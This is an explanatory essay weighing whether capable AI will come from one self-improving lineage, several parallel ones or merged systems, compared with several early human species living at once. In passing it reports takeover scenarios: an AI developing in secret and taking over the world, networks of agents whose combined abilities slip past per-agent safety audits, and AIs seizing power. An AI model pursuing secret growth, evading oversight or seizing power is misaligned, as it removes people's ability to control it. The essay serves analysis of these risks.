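# Will highly capable AI come from one improving system, several at once, or a merger?

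## What are the possible routes to a highly capable AI system?

Many of the organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) are aiming for a system that can do most of the work people do with their minds. If they succeed, AI that matches the best human experts across most kinds of work could arrive in three ways. A single system may reach that level while no other is close. Several developers may each build such a system within months of each other. Or an engineer may assemble one from existing parts, none of which could do the work alone.

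A lineage is a series of AI systems in which each version builds on the last, usually at one developer. OpenAI's GPT models form one lineage and Google's Gemini models another. In single-lineage emergence, one lineage reaches high capability through successive improvements, well ahead of all others. In parallel emergence, several separately developed systems reach similarly high capability at around the same time. Merging joins separate systems into one.

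People use "merging" for four different operations. In the first, model merging, a developer combines the learned parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of two or more trained models into one model, for instance by averaging two versions of the same model, one tuned for mathematics and the other for Japanese. Second, systems can keep their own parameters and work as a team, often under an orchestrator, a program or model that divides a task among several agents and combines their results. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as web search. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report: one agent finds the company filings, another extracts the revenue figures, a third analyses the trend, and the orchestrator writes up the result. Third, two systems with different goals might jointly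 design a successor that pursues a compromise between their aims, then hand their resources to it. Fourth, the projects that build the systems can combine, as when two companies put their chips, data and researchers into a single training run.

### Number, abruptness and route

Forecasters often conflate three questions: how many systems will reach high capability, how abrupt the change will be, and what route it will take. The route is either improvement within a lineage of systems or the joining of systems that were separate.

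The number of systems depends on what counts as one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. A million copies of one model count as one system because they share a lineage, while five models from five developers count as five, however alike they are. A team of copies of one model is a borderline case because it is organised like a merged system but comes from a single lineage.

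Several systems can improve quickly at the same time. If five developers each double their system's capability every three months, and none is ever more than two weeks behind the leader, all five systems will be sixteen times as capable after a year. The leader will never have been more than about 11 per cent ahead.

Progress in a single lineage can also be slow. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the arguments of the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example. In 1962 the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It was years ahead of everyone else and was working on its own means of improvement. But it lost most of its funding in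 the early 1970s and dispersed, and Hanson observes that the tools never seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. This was a team of people using software, not an AI, so the case shows only that a self-improving lineage can stay slow.

The route also doesn't determine how abrupt the change will be. Skills might accumulate gradually in a network of agents, or, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, the arrival of a much better orchestrator might raise the whole network's ability at once.

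### Takeoff, lag and self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Both ends are vague, and Genewein and colleagues try to define them more precisely. They place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) should reliably beat a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that matches the best experts across most work falls between the two.

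A local takeoff is one in which a single project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, whether quickly or slowly. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, wrote that the case for a local takeoff, or "FOOM", would hold just as well if the takeoff lasted two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but hardly unheard of. Another commenter raised what seems a better objection, that the longer a takeoff lasts, the more likely a second one is to begin somewhere else, however good the security. The pace of takeoff and the number of systems are therefore separate questions, but the answer to one affects the likely answer to the other.

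The term "slow takeoff" is confusing because many writers use it to mean a smooth takeoff. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, each generation of AI helps build the next throughout, whereas a sharp takeoff probably means that developers made little serious use of AI in AI research until near the end.

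Lag is the time a follower takes to reach a given capability after the leader does. The gap in ability that a given lag produces depends on how fast the field is moving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the product of gains from better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer six months behind has roughly a third of the leader's effective compute. If growth sped up to tenfold a month and the lag stayed at six months, the follower would have a millionth. Models of growth are needed to estimate whether the lag would stay the same.

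Recursive self-improvement is AI doing research that produces better AI, which can then do better research. According to Genewein and colleagues, this can happen in several ways. AI systems can write better code and design better chips for their successors. They can also produce proofs, software and worked solutions from which the next model learns. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman chess by learning from games it played against itself, while its basic design stayed fixed. A group of agents can also divide up its labour, which frees resources for more agents and finer specialisation. Recursive self-improvement therefore does not require a single system, and several rivals could each improve in this way separately. Weak forms of it are already happening, but nobody knows how far the process can go. It might accelerate for a long time, or it might stall because developers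 cannot produce reliable feedback on superhuman work quickly enough.

### How to measure a jump

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the forecasting project AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a jump in a measure of progress, sized by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If a score has been rising by *r* points a year and a new system scores *J* points above the trend, the discontinuity is *J*/*r* years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation is done on the logarithms of the scores. For example, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007 on a long-running list of chess program ratings. Every such figure depends on some judgement about how to extend the old trend.

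Large discontinuities in technological progress are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) lists ten events that clearly delivered more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate on at least one interesting measure, and 53 smaller or less certain cases. It excludes measures that start from zero, since the first scooter of a given brand is an infinite jump in the number of such scooters. The number of human-level AI systems is also such a measure. It will go from zero to one on some day whatever happens, so that jump is not evidence of how abruptly ability changed.

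Recursive self-improvement would not strictly be a discontinuity either, because each step might be only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts concedes that if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it would hardly be able to tell it from a discontinuity. Large discontinuities are very rare in technology generally, and the group was not convinced by any argument it had seen that one is more likely in AI, though it treats the question as open.

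How large an advance appears depends on whether a new system is compared with its developer's previous system or with the best system available from anyone. Suppose the best score in the world on a test has risen by ten points a year, and a developer whose last system scored 40 releases one that scores 90. At that rate, the developer has made five years of progress in one step. If a rival's system already scores 88, the best available score rises by only two points, or about ten weeks of progress. If the best rival system scores 60, it rises by 30 points, or three years of progress.

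AI Impacts uses audio players to make a related point. A good new player can spread to any number of machines almost for free, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Cheap copying therefore amplifies a jump that has already happened but seems unlikely to create one.

On every route, a new system's advance should be measured against the best that was already available. Where several developers have similarly capable systems, a leap by any one of them mostly closes a gap with the others. A lone leader has no rival to measure against, but it can be compared with its own previous version. If each version is a modest advance on the last, the best available ability rises smoothly even though one lineage holds all of it. A merged system may far outdo each of its parts, but the fair comparison is with the best single system of the day, or with the best team of systems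 that somebody could have put together a month earlier.

### Origins of the competing pictures

The idea of a single self-improving machine goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

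Good also thought the step from human level to ultraintelligence would be short. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. His argument gives no reason to expect only one such machine. It would apply equally well to five machines in five countries, and the idea of a single machine comes mainly from his use of the word "first".

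Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed that gap in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson summarised the case for a local takeoff roughly as follows. A machine can rewrite all of its own code and redesign its hardware, which people cannot do with their brains, so it improves faster as it gets smarter. A system that grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If the difference in growth is large enough, a single computer might go within days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky preferred to describe this in terms of feedback. When an AI turns much of its output back into improving its own ability to improve, progress stays flat below some threshold and explodes above it.

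Hanson objected to the idea that one small project could out-innovate everyone else combined. Useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers gained only a modest lead.

Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when earlier wins help a competitor win again. Information leaks, shared standards and a larger number of competitors shrink it. Yudkowsky added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. They disagree about which of these factors will dominate in AI. At a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement" and compared AI projects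 to species, whose members share genes only with each other. Hanson thought the scenario had a small chance of happening but said somebody should be working on it.

More recently, some researchers have considered routes that involve many agents. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe "patchwork AGI", general ability that first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They cite as a forerunner Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal that superintelligent abilities would come from many specialised AI services working together. Two papers from 2026 develop the idea further. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* discusses how patchwork AGI would complicate oversight, since every agent in a network might pass its own safety audit while the network had abilities that no audit had tested for. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* offers a mathematical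 model of how agents settle into different roles, in which crude agents can sustain a coder and a reviewer but nothing as complex as an organisation. All three works treat patchwork AGI as a hypothesis.

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI: larger scale, new kinds of algorithm, collectives of agents and recursive improvement. They expect progress along several at once, with gains on one helping the others. The routes to a highly capable AI system can also combine. For example, three lineages might reach human level within a few months of each other, each already running as a team of agents, and two of the three developers might then pool their projects.

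## What does the record of several human species living at once show?

For most of the past few hundred thousand years, several human species were alive at the same time. Their record is an obvious comparison for several AI systems emerging in parallel, and it probably includes a case of merging. In biology, a lineage is a chain of populations, each descended from the one before.

### Which species overlapped, and when

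Modern humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans share an ancestor that lived in Africa about 600,000 years ago. The New York Times (2025) dates the split between Neanderthals and Denisovans to about 400,000 years ago, after their ancestors had left Africa. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, and Denisovans lived in Siberia and eastern Asia. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. It may descend from members of a much older species, *Homo erectus*, who became stranded there more than a million years ago.

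Most of the figures below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). The dates for Flores come from *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue*, and the upper figure for *Homo naledi* comes from Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

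| Species | Where | Age of known fossils (years) | Brain volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Africa, later worldwide | 300,000 or 230,000 to the present | 1,499 on average before 10,000 years ago; 1,330 today |
| Neanderthals | Europe, western Asia | 175,000 or older, to about 40,000 | 1,415 on average |
| Denisovans | Siberia, China | about 200,000 to 66,000 | 1,420 (one skull) |
| *H. erectus*, late form | Java | about 110,000 | 1,148 on average |
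| *H. floresiensis* | Flores | about 700,000 to 50,000 | 426 (one skull) |
| *H. naledi* | South Africa | about 300,000 | 465 to 610 |

Based on these dates, at least five species were alive about 110,000 years ago. They include every species in the table except *H. naledi*, which may have overlapped with the first *H. sapiens*. The true number was probably higher. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)* (Curnoe, Sauffi and colleagues, 2025) counts another small island species, *H. luzonensis*, among those already in Southeast Asia when *H. sapiens* arrived.

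Finds from 2025 and 2026 have changed the picture of the Denisovans most. Geneticists first identified them in 2010 from DNA in a Siberian finger bone, but for fifteen years nobody knew what they looked like. Then researchers used proteins and DNA to identify a massive skull from Harbin, China, at least 146,000 years old, as Denisovan, as Scientific American reported in *First Near-Complete Denisovan Skull Reveals What This Ancient Human Cousin Looked Like*. In September 2026 a team described five more Denisovan remains from Bianfu Cave in southwest China, found in layers between 167,000 and 134,000 years old. They include the first known Denisovan forearm bone, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Denisovan Radius Discovered for First Time in Southwest China* (2026).

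New evidence can lower the count of human species as well as raise it. Some researchers had proposed a separate species, *Homo juluensis*, that included fossils from Xujiayao in northern China. Anthropology.net's *Xujiayao Denisovan Fossils* (2026) reports that proteins from two of the bones now point to Denisovans instead. Cassella's *Ancient Fossils Reveal a Mysterious Human Lineage in Southern China* (December 2026) reports that researchers may have found a lineage distinct from Neanderthals, Denisovans and modern humans. The evidence is thin, as it consists of four isolated teeth, all at least 43,000 years old.

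Three of the overlapping species had brains of about the same size. Tattersall and colleagues conclude that brains enlarged independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, in Africa, Europe and Asia. But those lineages may have started with brains that were already large. *Homo heidelbergensis*, which many researchers treat as the ancestor of both Neanderthals and *H. sapiens*, averaged 1,227 ml. If it was the ancestor, which Tattersall and colleagues call a big "if", both lines inherited brains of about that size and then enlarged them separately, by about 190 ml in Neanderthals and about 270 ml in early *H. sapiens*.

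Brains did not grow larger in every human lineage. *H. floresiensis* and *H. naledi* had brains about a third the size of ours long after larger-brained species had appeared. Brain size is also only a rough guide to ability. Mahon notes that living people's brains range from about 1,100 to 1,800 grams with no apparent effect on intellect, and that *H. floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with one of the smallest brains in the genus.

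### Did brains grow, or did larger-brained species win?

Average brain size can rise without any species changing. Suppose two equally numerous species have brains of 900 ml and 1,100 ml, for an average of 1,000 ml. The average rises to 1,100 ml if brains in both species grow by 100 ml, but also if the smaller-brained species dies out and the other stays the same. With a few hundred skulls spread over three million years, it is hard to tell which of these happened.

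The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge favoured replacement. According to *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026), they argued that average brain size grew among hominins (humans and their extinct relatives after the split from chimpanzees) because some unchanging species did better than others. They held that nobody had detected gradual change within any hominin species.

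Tattersall and colleagues also doubt that brains grew much within species, and think most of the growth happened when new species arose. East African skulls show no consistent increase between about two million and 900,000 years ago. By about 600,000 years ago, *H. heidelbergensis* appears with a much larger brain. The best evidence for growth within a species comes from Java, where *H. erectus* skulls average 917 ml at the oldest large site, 986 ml at a later one and 1,148 ml at the youngest. Tattersall and colleagues accept that this trend is striking, but point out that it weakens if the youngest skulls belong to a separate species.

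Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tried to separate statistically the effect of large-brained species replacing small-brained ones from the effect of brains growing within species. They assembled 285 skulls with measurable brain volumes. Because nobody is sure how the species are related, they drew 1,000 family trees at random from a large set that fitted the anatomical, genetic and dating evidence. They also made 1,000 versions of the skull data, varying each skull's species, age and body mass within plausible limits. They then split each skull's age into the average age of its species and how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. If replacement drove the increase, a species' average age should predict its brain size, and if growth within species did, an individual's place in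 its species' history should predict its brain size.

Later members of a species had larger brains for their body mass than earlier members. Once the analysis accounted for this growth and for body mass, later species showed no further advantage. The number of times a lineage had branched made no difference either, which counts against the idea that the formation of new species drove the increase. Growth was slow in early hominins such as *Australopithecus africanus* and faster in later species. It was fastest in Neanderthals, though Tattersall and colleagues consider the trend within Neanderthals not clear-cut. Püschel and colleagues left out the Denisovans because they had no brain volumes for them. The Harbin skull was identified as Denisovan a year later.

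Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that Du and colleagues traced 64 to 88 per cent of the increase in hominin brain size to growth within lineages, and the rest to the turnover of species. These percentages depend on how many species the classification recognises. If a palaeontologist divides one slowly growing lineage into three named species, growth that used to count as change within a species can become a difference between species, as with the Javanese skulls. This is a weakness because classifications of these fossils keep changing. Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping*, found that the skulls closest to the Denisovans' predicted anatomy included Dali, from China, and Kabwe 1, from Africa, both of which Tattersall and colleagues had assigned to *H. heidelbergensis*. Still, even Du and colleagues' lowest estimate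 attributes almost two-thirds of the growth to change within lineages.

That growth came in bursts. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils, grouped them into intervals of 100,000 years and tested which stretches differed from random drift. Four phases emerged:

- from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, little change;
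- from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago, growth;
- from 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago, little change again;
- from 700,000 to about 10,000 years ago, growth.

The boundaries are uncertain by several hundred thousand years. Gingerich also found that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, more than a thousand times the average rate over the whole period. Most short-term changes must therefore have cancelled out. Evolution could have enlarged the brain far faster than it did, so a speed limit alone does not explain the long plateaus. Because the series treats the fossils as one broad lineage, it cannot show whether a burst of growth happened within species or between them.

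The evidence on the whole favours brain growth within lineages, with several lineages growing during the same period. The cause is less clear. Püschel and colleagues think the acceleration fits a feedback loop in which larger brains made social life, tools or language more complex, which favoured still larger brains. Tattersall and colleagues instead suggest competition between species, partly because the increase occurred in such different places and climates. Ben‐Dor and Barkai argue that a single pressure could have enlarged brains in every lineage that faced it and eliminated the lineages that responded least.

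### An ancestral split and rejoining

Separate human lineages also interbred. Neanderthals and Denisovans both left DNA in people alive today, so they were not species in the strict sense of groups that cannot have fertile offspring together. There may have been older contacts too. In 2026 researchers recovered proteins from the teeth of six *H. erectus* individuals who lived in China about 400,000 years ago and found a variant that also occurs in Denisovans. This suggests that the two groups met, according to Asia Research News' *Ancient teeth hint at interactions between archaic humans*, but the anthropologist John Hawks told Lewis (2026) that the same variant could have arisen twice by chance.

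Everyone now alive may descend from a much larger merger. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, infer that two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and came together again about 300,000 years ago. One contributed about 80 per cent of the ancestry of living people, and the other about 20 per cent.

Their method needs only one person's genome. Everyone has two copies of each stretch of DNA, one from each parent, and both descend from a single ancestral copy. The more the two copies differ, the older that ancestral copy is. Its age varies from stretch to stretch because chromosomes swap pieces over the generations. Geneticists have long used the spread of these ages to estimate the size of past populations, because the ancestral copy is usually older in a larger population. But a population split has a similar effect.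 If one copy came down through population A and the other through population B, their ancestral copy must be older than the split. Any history with a split gives exactly the same spread of ages as some history of a single population that changes in size.

Cousins and colleagues therefore also use the order of the ages along the chromosome. When one of the two copies switches from an ancestor in A to an ancestor in B, the age of the common ancestor jumps to before the split. A single freely mixing population can produce the same overall distribution of ages, but the probabilities of moving from one age to another along the chromosome would be different. The team's program, cobraa, calculates how well each kind of history fits the sequence.

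On simulated genomes, the program could usually recover a minority contribution as small as 5 per cent, though it underestimated large ones. When the simulated population had never split, a model with a split fitted no better than one without. The team then applied the program to 26 people from 26 populations around the world, and a history with a split fitted much better for all of them. The program found little sign of a split in the genome of the parti-coloured bat, so it doesn't find one in every species.

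Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA provided a check, because the program had not used it. Living people's DNA is much closer to that of both groups in the stretches the program assigned to population A than in the stretches it assigned to B. We would expect this if Neanderthals and Denisovans had branched off from population A.

Natural selection seems to have removed some of B's contribution after the merger. DNA from B is scarcer close to genes, where a change is more likely to affect the body, than in the stretches between them. Cousins and colleagues suggest that B's variants were harmful in combination with a genome that came mostly from A. Damaging mutations that B had already accumulated could also explain the pattern, but these usually build up in small populations, and the program estimates that B was the larger of the two. The pattern is real but weak. The coefficients for the correlation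 with distance from genes are only about 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match, although the abstract describes this correlation as strong. A comparison with a map of where selection acts on the genome gives higher values, between 0.23 and 0.30.

B's DNA was not harmful everywhere in the genome. Unusually many of the genes richest in it are involved in how nerve cells connect and signal to each other. This doesn't establish that the merger improved the brain, because a list of genes does not show what the variants did or whether they made anyone more capable.

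The merger may also have been less abrupt than this account implies. *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* (Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues, 2023) compares models of African history using 290 genomes, including 44 from the Nama people of southern Africa. Its best models contain two or more ancestral populations that separated between 1.2 and 1.7 million years ago but kept exchanging migrants for hundreds of thousands of years. In the best-fitting model, the populations merged at different times in different places. A merger about 119,000 years ago produced the ancestors of the Nama. Another, about 98,000 years ago, combined two populations in equal parts and produced the ancestors of eastern and western Africans, and of everyone outside Africa.

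Both studies indicate that our ancestors did not form a single well-mixed population, and they give similar dates for the original separation. They differ on how separate the branches were. Cousins and colleagues' model assumes complete isolation until one merger, though they accept that the real history was probably more complicated. If Ragsdale and colleagues are right, the ancestral populations were about as different as human populations are today, and "merging" means closer contact within one species rather than the joining of two. Ragsdale and colleagues, who published first, also warned that migration between populations can produce false signs of selection, which is another reason for caution about the faint pattern near genes.

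### Did the rejoining bring a jump?

The fossil series shows no sign of a jump in brain size 300,000 years ago. The last phase of growth that Gingerich identifies began about 400,000 years before the rejoining and continued long after it. With fossils in 100,000-year intervals, a modest jump could go unnoticed, but a large one should be visible.

Stone tools do not match the date of the rejoining well either. Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that the number of steps needed to make a tool stayed almost flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose. Throwing spears, built shelters and tools with handles all appeared during the time of *H. heidelbergensis*, which Tattersall and colleagues place between about 600,000 and 200,000 years ago. By their dating, symbolic thought, which they link to the invention of language, began about 100,000 years ago or somewhat earlier, some 200,000 years after the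 rejoining.

Anatomy gives the closest match. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco are about 300,000 years old, have braincase volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 ml, and share some features with living people. Many researchers count them as the earliest *H. sapiens*, though Tattersall and colleagues do not. But Neanderthals reached similar volumes, and their line had split off about 300,000 years before the rejoining, so a large brain did not require the merger. The comparison is imperfect because some DNA from the ancestors of modern humans later passed into Neanderthals, and Cousins and colleagues could not tell whether it came from A or B.

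Ragsdale and colleagues' dates fit the archaeology better, because they put mergers at 119,000 and 98,000 years ago, close to the beginning of symbolic behaviour. However, both the mergers and the first symbolic behaviour are only loosely dated, and closeness in time is weak evidence that one caused the other. Brain size did not change then, though the average volume of *H. sapiens* brains has since fallen by about 170 ml. Tattersall and colleagues attribute this fall to symbolic thinking needing less brain tissue.

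### Why only one species remains

Tattersall and colleagues prefer competition as the explanation. They think language and symbolic thought let *H. sapiens* plan better than any other species, and that it eliminated the others as it spread. The timing fits in several cases. *H. sapiens* expanded out of Africa about 50,000 years ago, the last known *H. floresiensis* fossils are about that old, and the Neanderthals were gone soon after 40,000 years ago. No one could have predicted this outcome from brain volume, since Neanderthal brains were as large as those of the people who replaced them.

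Competition with *H. sapiens* cannot explain every disappearance, though. The latest known *H. erectus* fossils from Java date from about 110,000 years ago, well before our species' main expansion out of Africa. *H. erectus* may have survived longer than the known fossils show.

A population can also disappear by joining another. According to Cousins and colleagues, population B disappeared this way and supplied about a fifth of the DNA of living people. Absorption is harder to establish for the Neanderthals. Ragsdale and colleagues assume that Neanderthals contributed 1.5 per cent of Europeans' ancestry. A contribution that small could have come from a large population that mostly died out without descendants, or from a very small one that interbred completely with the newcomers. Selection has since removed some Neanderthal DNA, so the original share was probably higher.

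Climate is a third possibility. A cold or dry spell can shrink a population's range and leave small groups that a bad decade might wipe out. But cold alone doesn't adequately explain the disappearance of the Neanderthals and Denisovans, who had already survived at least one glacial period. The Denisovans of Bianfu Cave lived through part of a glacial period in a region that stayed relatively warm and rich in food. If *H. sapiens* later occupied such refuges, a change in climate that earlier populations had survived could have killed later ones.

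## Does the comparison with early human species carry over to machines?

The comparison between human species and AI systems can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. Several human species with large brains lived at the same time, and their brains grew during the same period.
2. This happened because they had a recent common ancestor and faced similar pressures.
3. AI developers also start from common methods and face similar pressures.

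If all three premises hold, several near-human machines should appear close together too. Fossils and DNA support the first premise well. The second is plausible, though palaeontologists disagree about which pressures mattered. The third is about machines and needs separate evidence. Even then, the conclusion is only that several systems would appear. They might not all last, and only one of the human species did.

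No published work appears to make the argument in exactly this form. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) come fairly close in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that if AI follows the path of earlier leaps in intelligence, the next leap will be "plural" and "social". But they mean a society of people and AI agents, not several rival lineages, so a million agents all running on one model would fit their description.

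Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) makes a similar comparison in an imaginary dialogue set when humans had only just begun to talk. One character expects them to transform the planet. The other, a sceptic, asks why only hominids should take off, arguing that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome and so should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. This is close to the case for parallel emergence, and Yudkowsky gave it to the character who turns out to be wrong. He accepted that the dialogue was a surface analogy and proved nothing about AI.

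Yudkowsky (2013) used the same idea in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to test whether each gain in intelligence was harder for evolution to produce than the last. If it was, trailing species should have had time to catch up, and it would be surprising for one species to dominate. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has taken over the "poison niche". Since one species does dominate thinking, he inferred that the difficulty of further gains did not rise steeply.

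He compares humans with chimpanzees, but the test comes out differently if it includes the other human species. For more than 100,000 years, *H. sapiens* had nearly even competitors, at least in brain size. This doesn't show that further improvement was getting harder, either. The large-brained species may have had similar-sized brains because they inherited most of that volume from a shared ancestor.

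*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) mentions that humans helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction, and suggests that AI could leave people "a displaced, second-class species". Several human species were alive 110,000 years ago and only one is alive today, so the comparison can support a forecast of several AI systems or of one, depending on which period is used. Choosing between these forecasts requires some explanation of why the number of species fell.

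### Have early movers gained less each time?

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) looked at similar past cases because he distrusted forecasts built from imagined details. He counted perhaps four: the first animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. After each, growth settled at a much faster rate.

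According to Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years and the number of farmers about every 900 years, while the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Hanson expected a similar transition to cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, though dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks to three months. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* reports that he later forecast a transition of roughly a decade, followed by a doubling every few months or faster, which fits that calculation better.

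The group that started each transition gained on everyone else, but Hanson thought the gain had shrunk each time. He gave three reasons.

As growth has sped up, each doubling has spanned fewer human generations. Suppose an innovator's lead lasts a tenth of a doubling time and a generation lasts 25 years. Hunter-gatherers would then have kept a lead for 1,000 generations, early farmers for between three and four, and industrialists for a year and a half. A group that grows one per cent faster than its neighbours in each generation will outgrow them about 20,000-fold over the hunter-gatherers' lead, but by less than 4 per cent over the early farmers'.

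The central reason is better sharing of information. When lineages cannot share what they have learned, an insight can spread only if those who hold it displace everyone else. This is true of a useful mutation, which stays within its species. But neighbours can copy a better plough, so it can reach the next valley without its inventor's descendants moving there.

Competitors now depend on one another more than early human species did, and a trading partner is harder to displace than an independent competitor. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe, because their economies were intertwined. Western Europe as a whole gained considerably more on outsiders.

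Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He admitted that the point about generations depends on the length of a generation, and AI could reverse it. If a trained model can be copied in minutes, even a doubling time of one month allows thousands of generations of copies. He considered the trends towards sharing and dependence more robust.

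Hanson later restated his position, writing that large parts of the existing world had "exploded together" in past transitions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* thought this was obviously wrong. Humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in part of East Africa. Farming began among 100,000 to a million people in Mesopotamia, and industry among a few million in Britain. Each group's way of life took over the world, and hunter-gatherers have almost disappeared.

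The reply is right that each transition began in a small place. But "taking over" can mean either replacing others or being copied by them. The other human species disappeared and left only traces of DNA, while most of the world's factories belong to people with no British ancestors, who copied the methods. We would expect this difference from Hanson's central reason. Farming also began independently in several other regions, including China and Mexico, in some cases thousands of years after Mesopotamia, so even farming emerged partly in parallel.

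Hanson's trend is still a weak basis for a forecast. It has three or four data points, and he called the earliest ones speculative. The starting groups got larger in absolute terms, but not as a share of humanity. He estimated that about 4 million people were alive when farming began, so the first farmers made up between 2.5 and 25 per cent of humanity, while Britain had only about one per cent of the world's people in the eighteenth century. Despite the disagreement, the commenter thought AI development was already more spread out than any of these transitions was at its start, counting its workforce, capital, energy and land.

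### Could a small difference decide the outcome?

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect one AI to pull ahead because they think intelligence has thresholds. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about a single powerful AI called Sable. An online note to the book, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, defends that choice by comparing two nuclear chain reactions. Each neutron produces an average of 0.98 new neutrons in one reaction and 1.02 in the other. The reactions are very similar at first, but if each begins with 1,000 neutrons, after 500 rounds the weaker one has very probably died out and the stronger one has about 20 million.

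Yudkowsky and Soares use the gap between chimpanzees and humans as their biological example. They explain in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that a human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger. It reached that size in small steps, yet only humans have been to the moon. Human societies drew away from chimpanzee societies slowly at first and then quickly, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that evolution itself made a sudden jump.

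According to Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, the biologist John Maynard Smith regarded human-level intelligence as a true discontinuity, and ranked human language with the origin of sex and of multicellular life as a major transition in evolution, even though it involved just one species. But more than one species may have been involved. Scientific American's *The Human Strain* describes cave paintings in Spain dated to 65,000 years ago, about 20,000 years before *H. sapiens* is estimated to have arrived in Europe, so Neanderthals may have painted them.

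Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows what carried humans over the threshold, if there was one. It might have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to become good enough. For AI, they suggest long-term memory, continuous learning, or the ability to build better AI. Size alone looks like a poor candidate. By the figures they cite, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, though the GPT-4 figure is an unofficial estimate. That is five successive fourfold increases, each proportionally as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's.

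In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that the jump from chimpanzees to humans cannot be repeated, because it came from gaining symbolic language and cumulative technology, which chimpanzees lack in any comparable form, and a species can gain these for the first time only once. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this argument. AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so neither need be a threshold for them.

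They also concede that there might be no gap, with many companies improving their AIs slowly and in lockstep, though they consider this less likely. They admit that they wrote their story about a single AI partly because one about several would be harder to write. They think the difference matters little to humanity, because a group of AIs could seize power just as one could.

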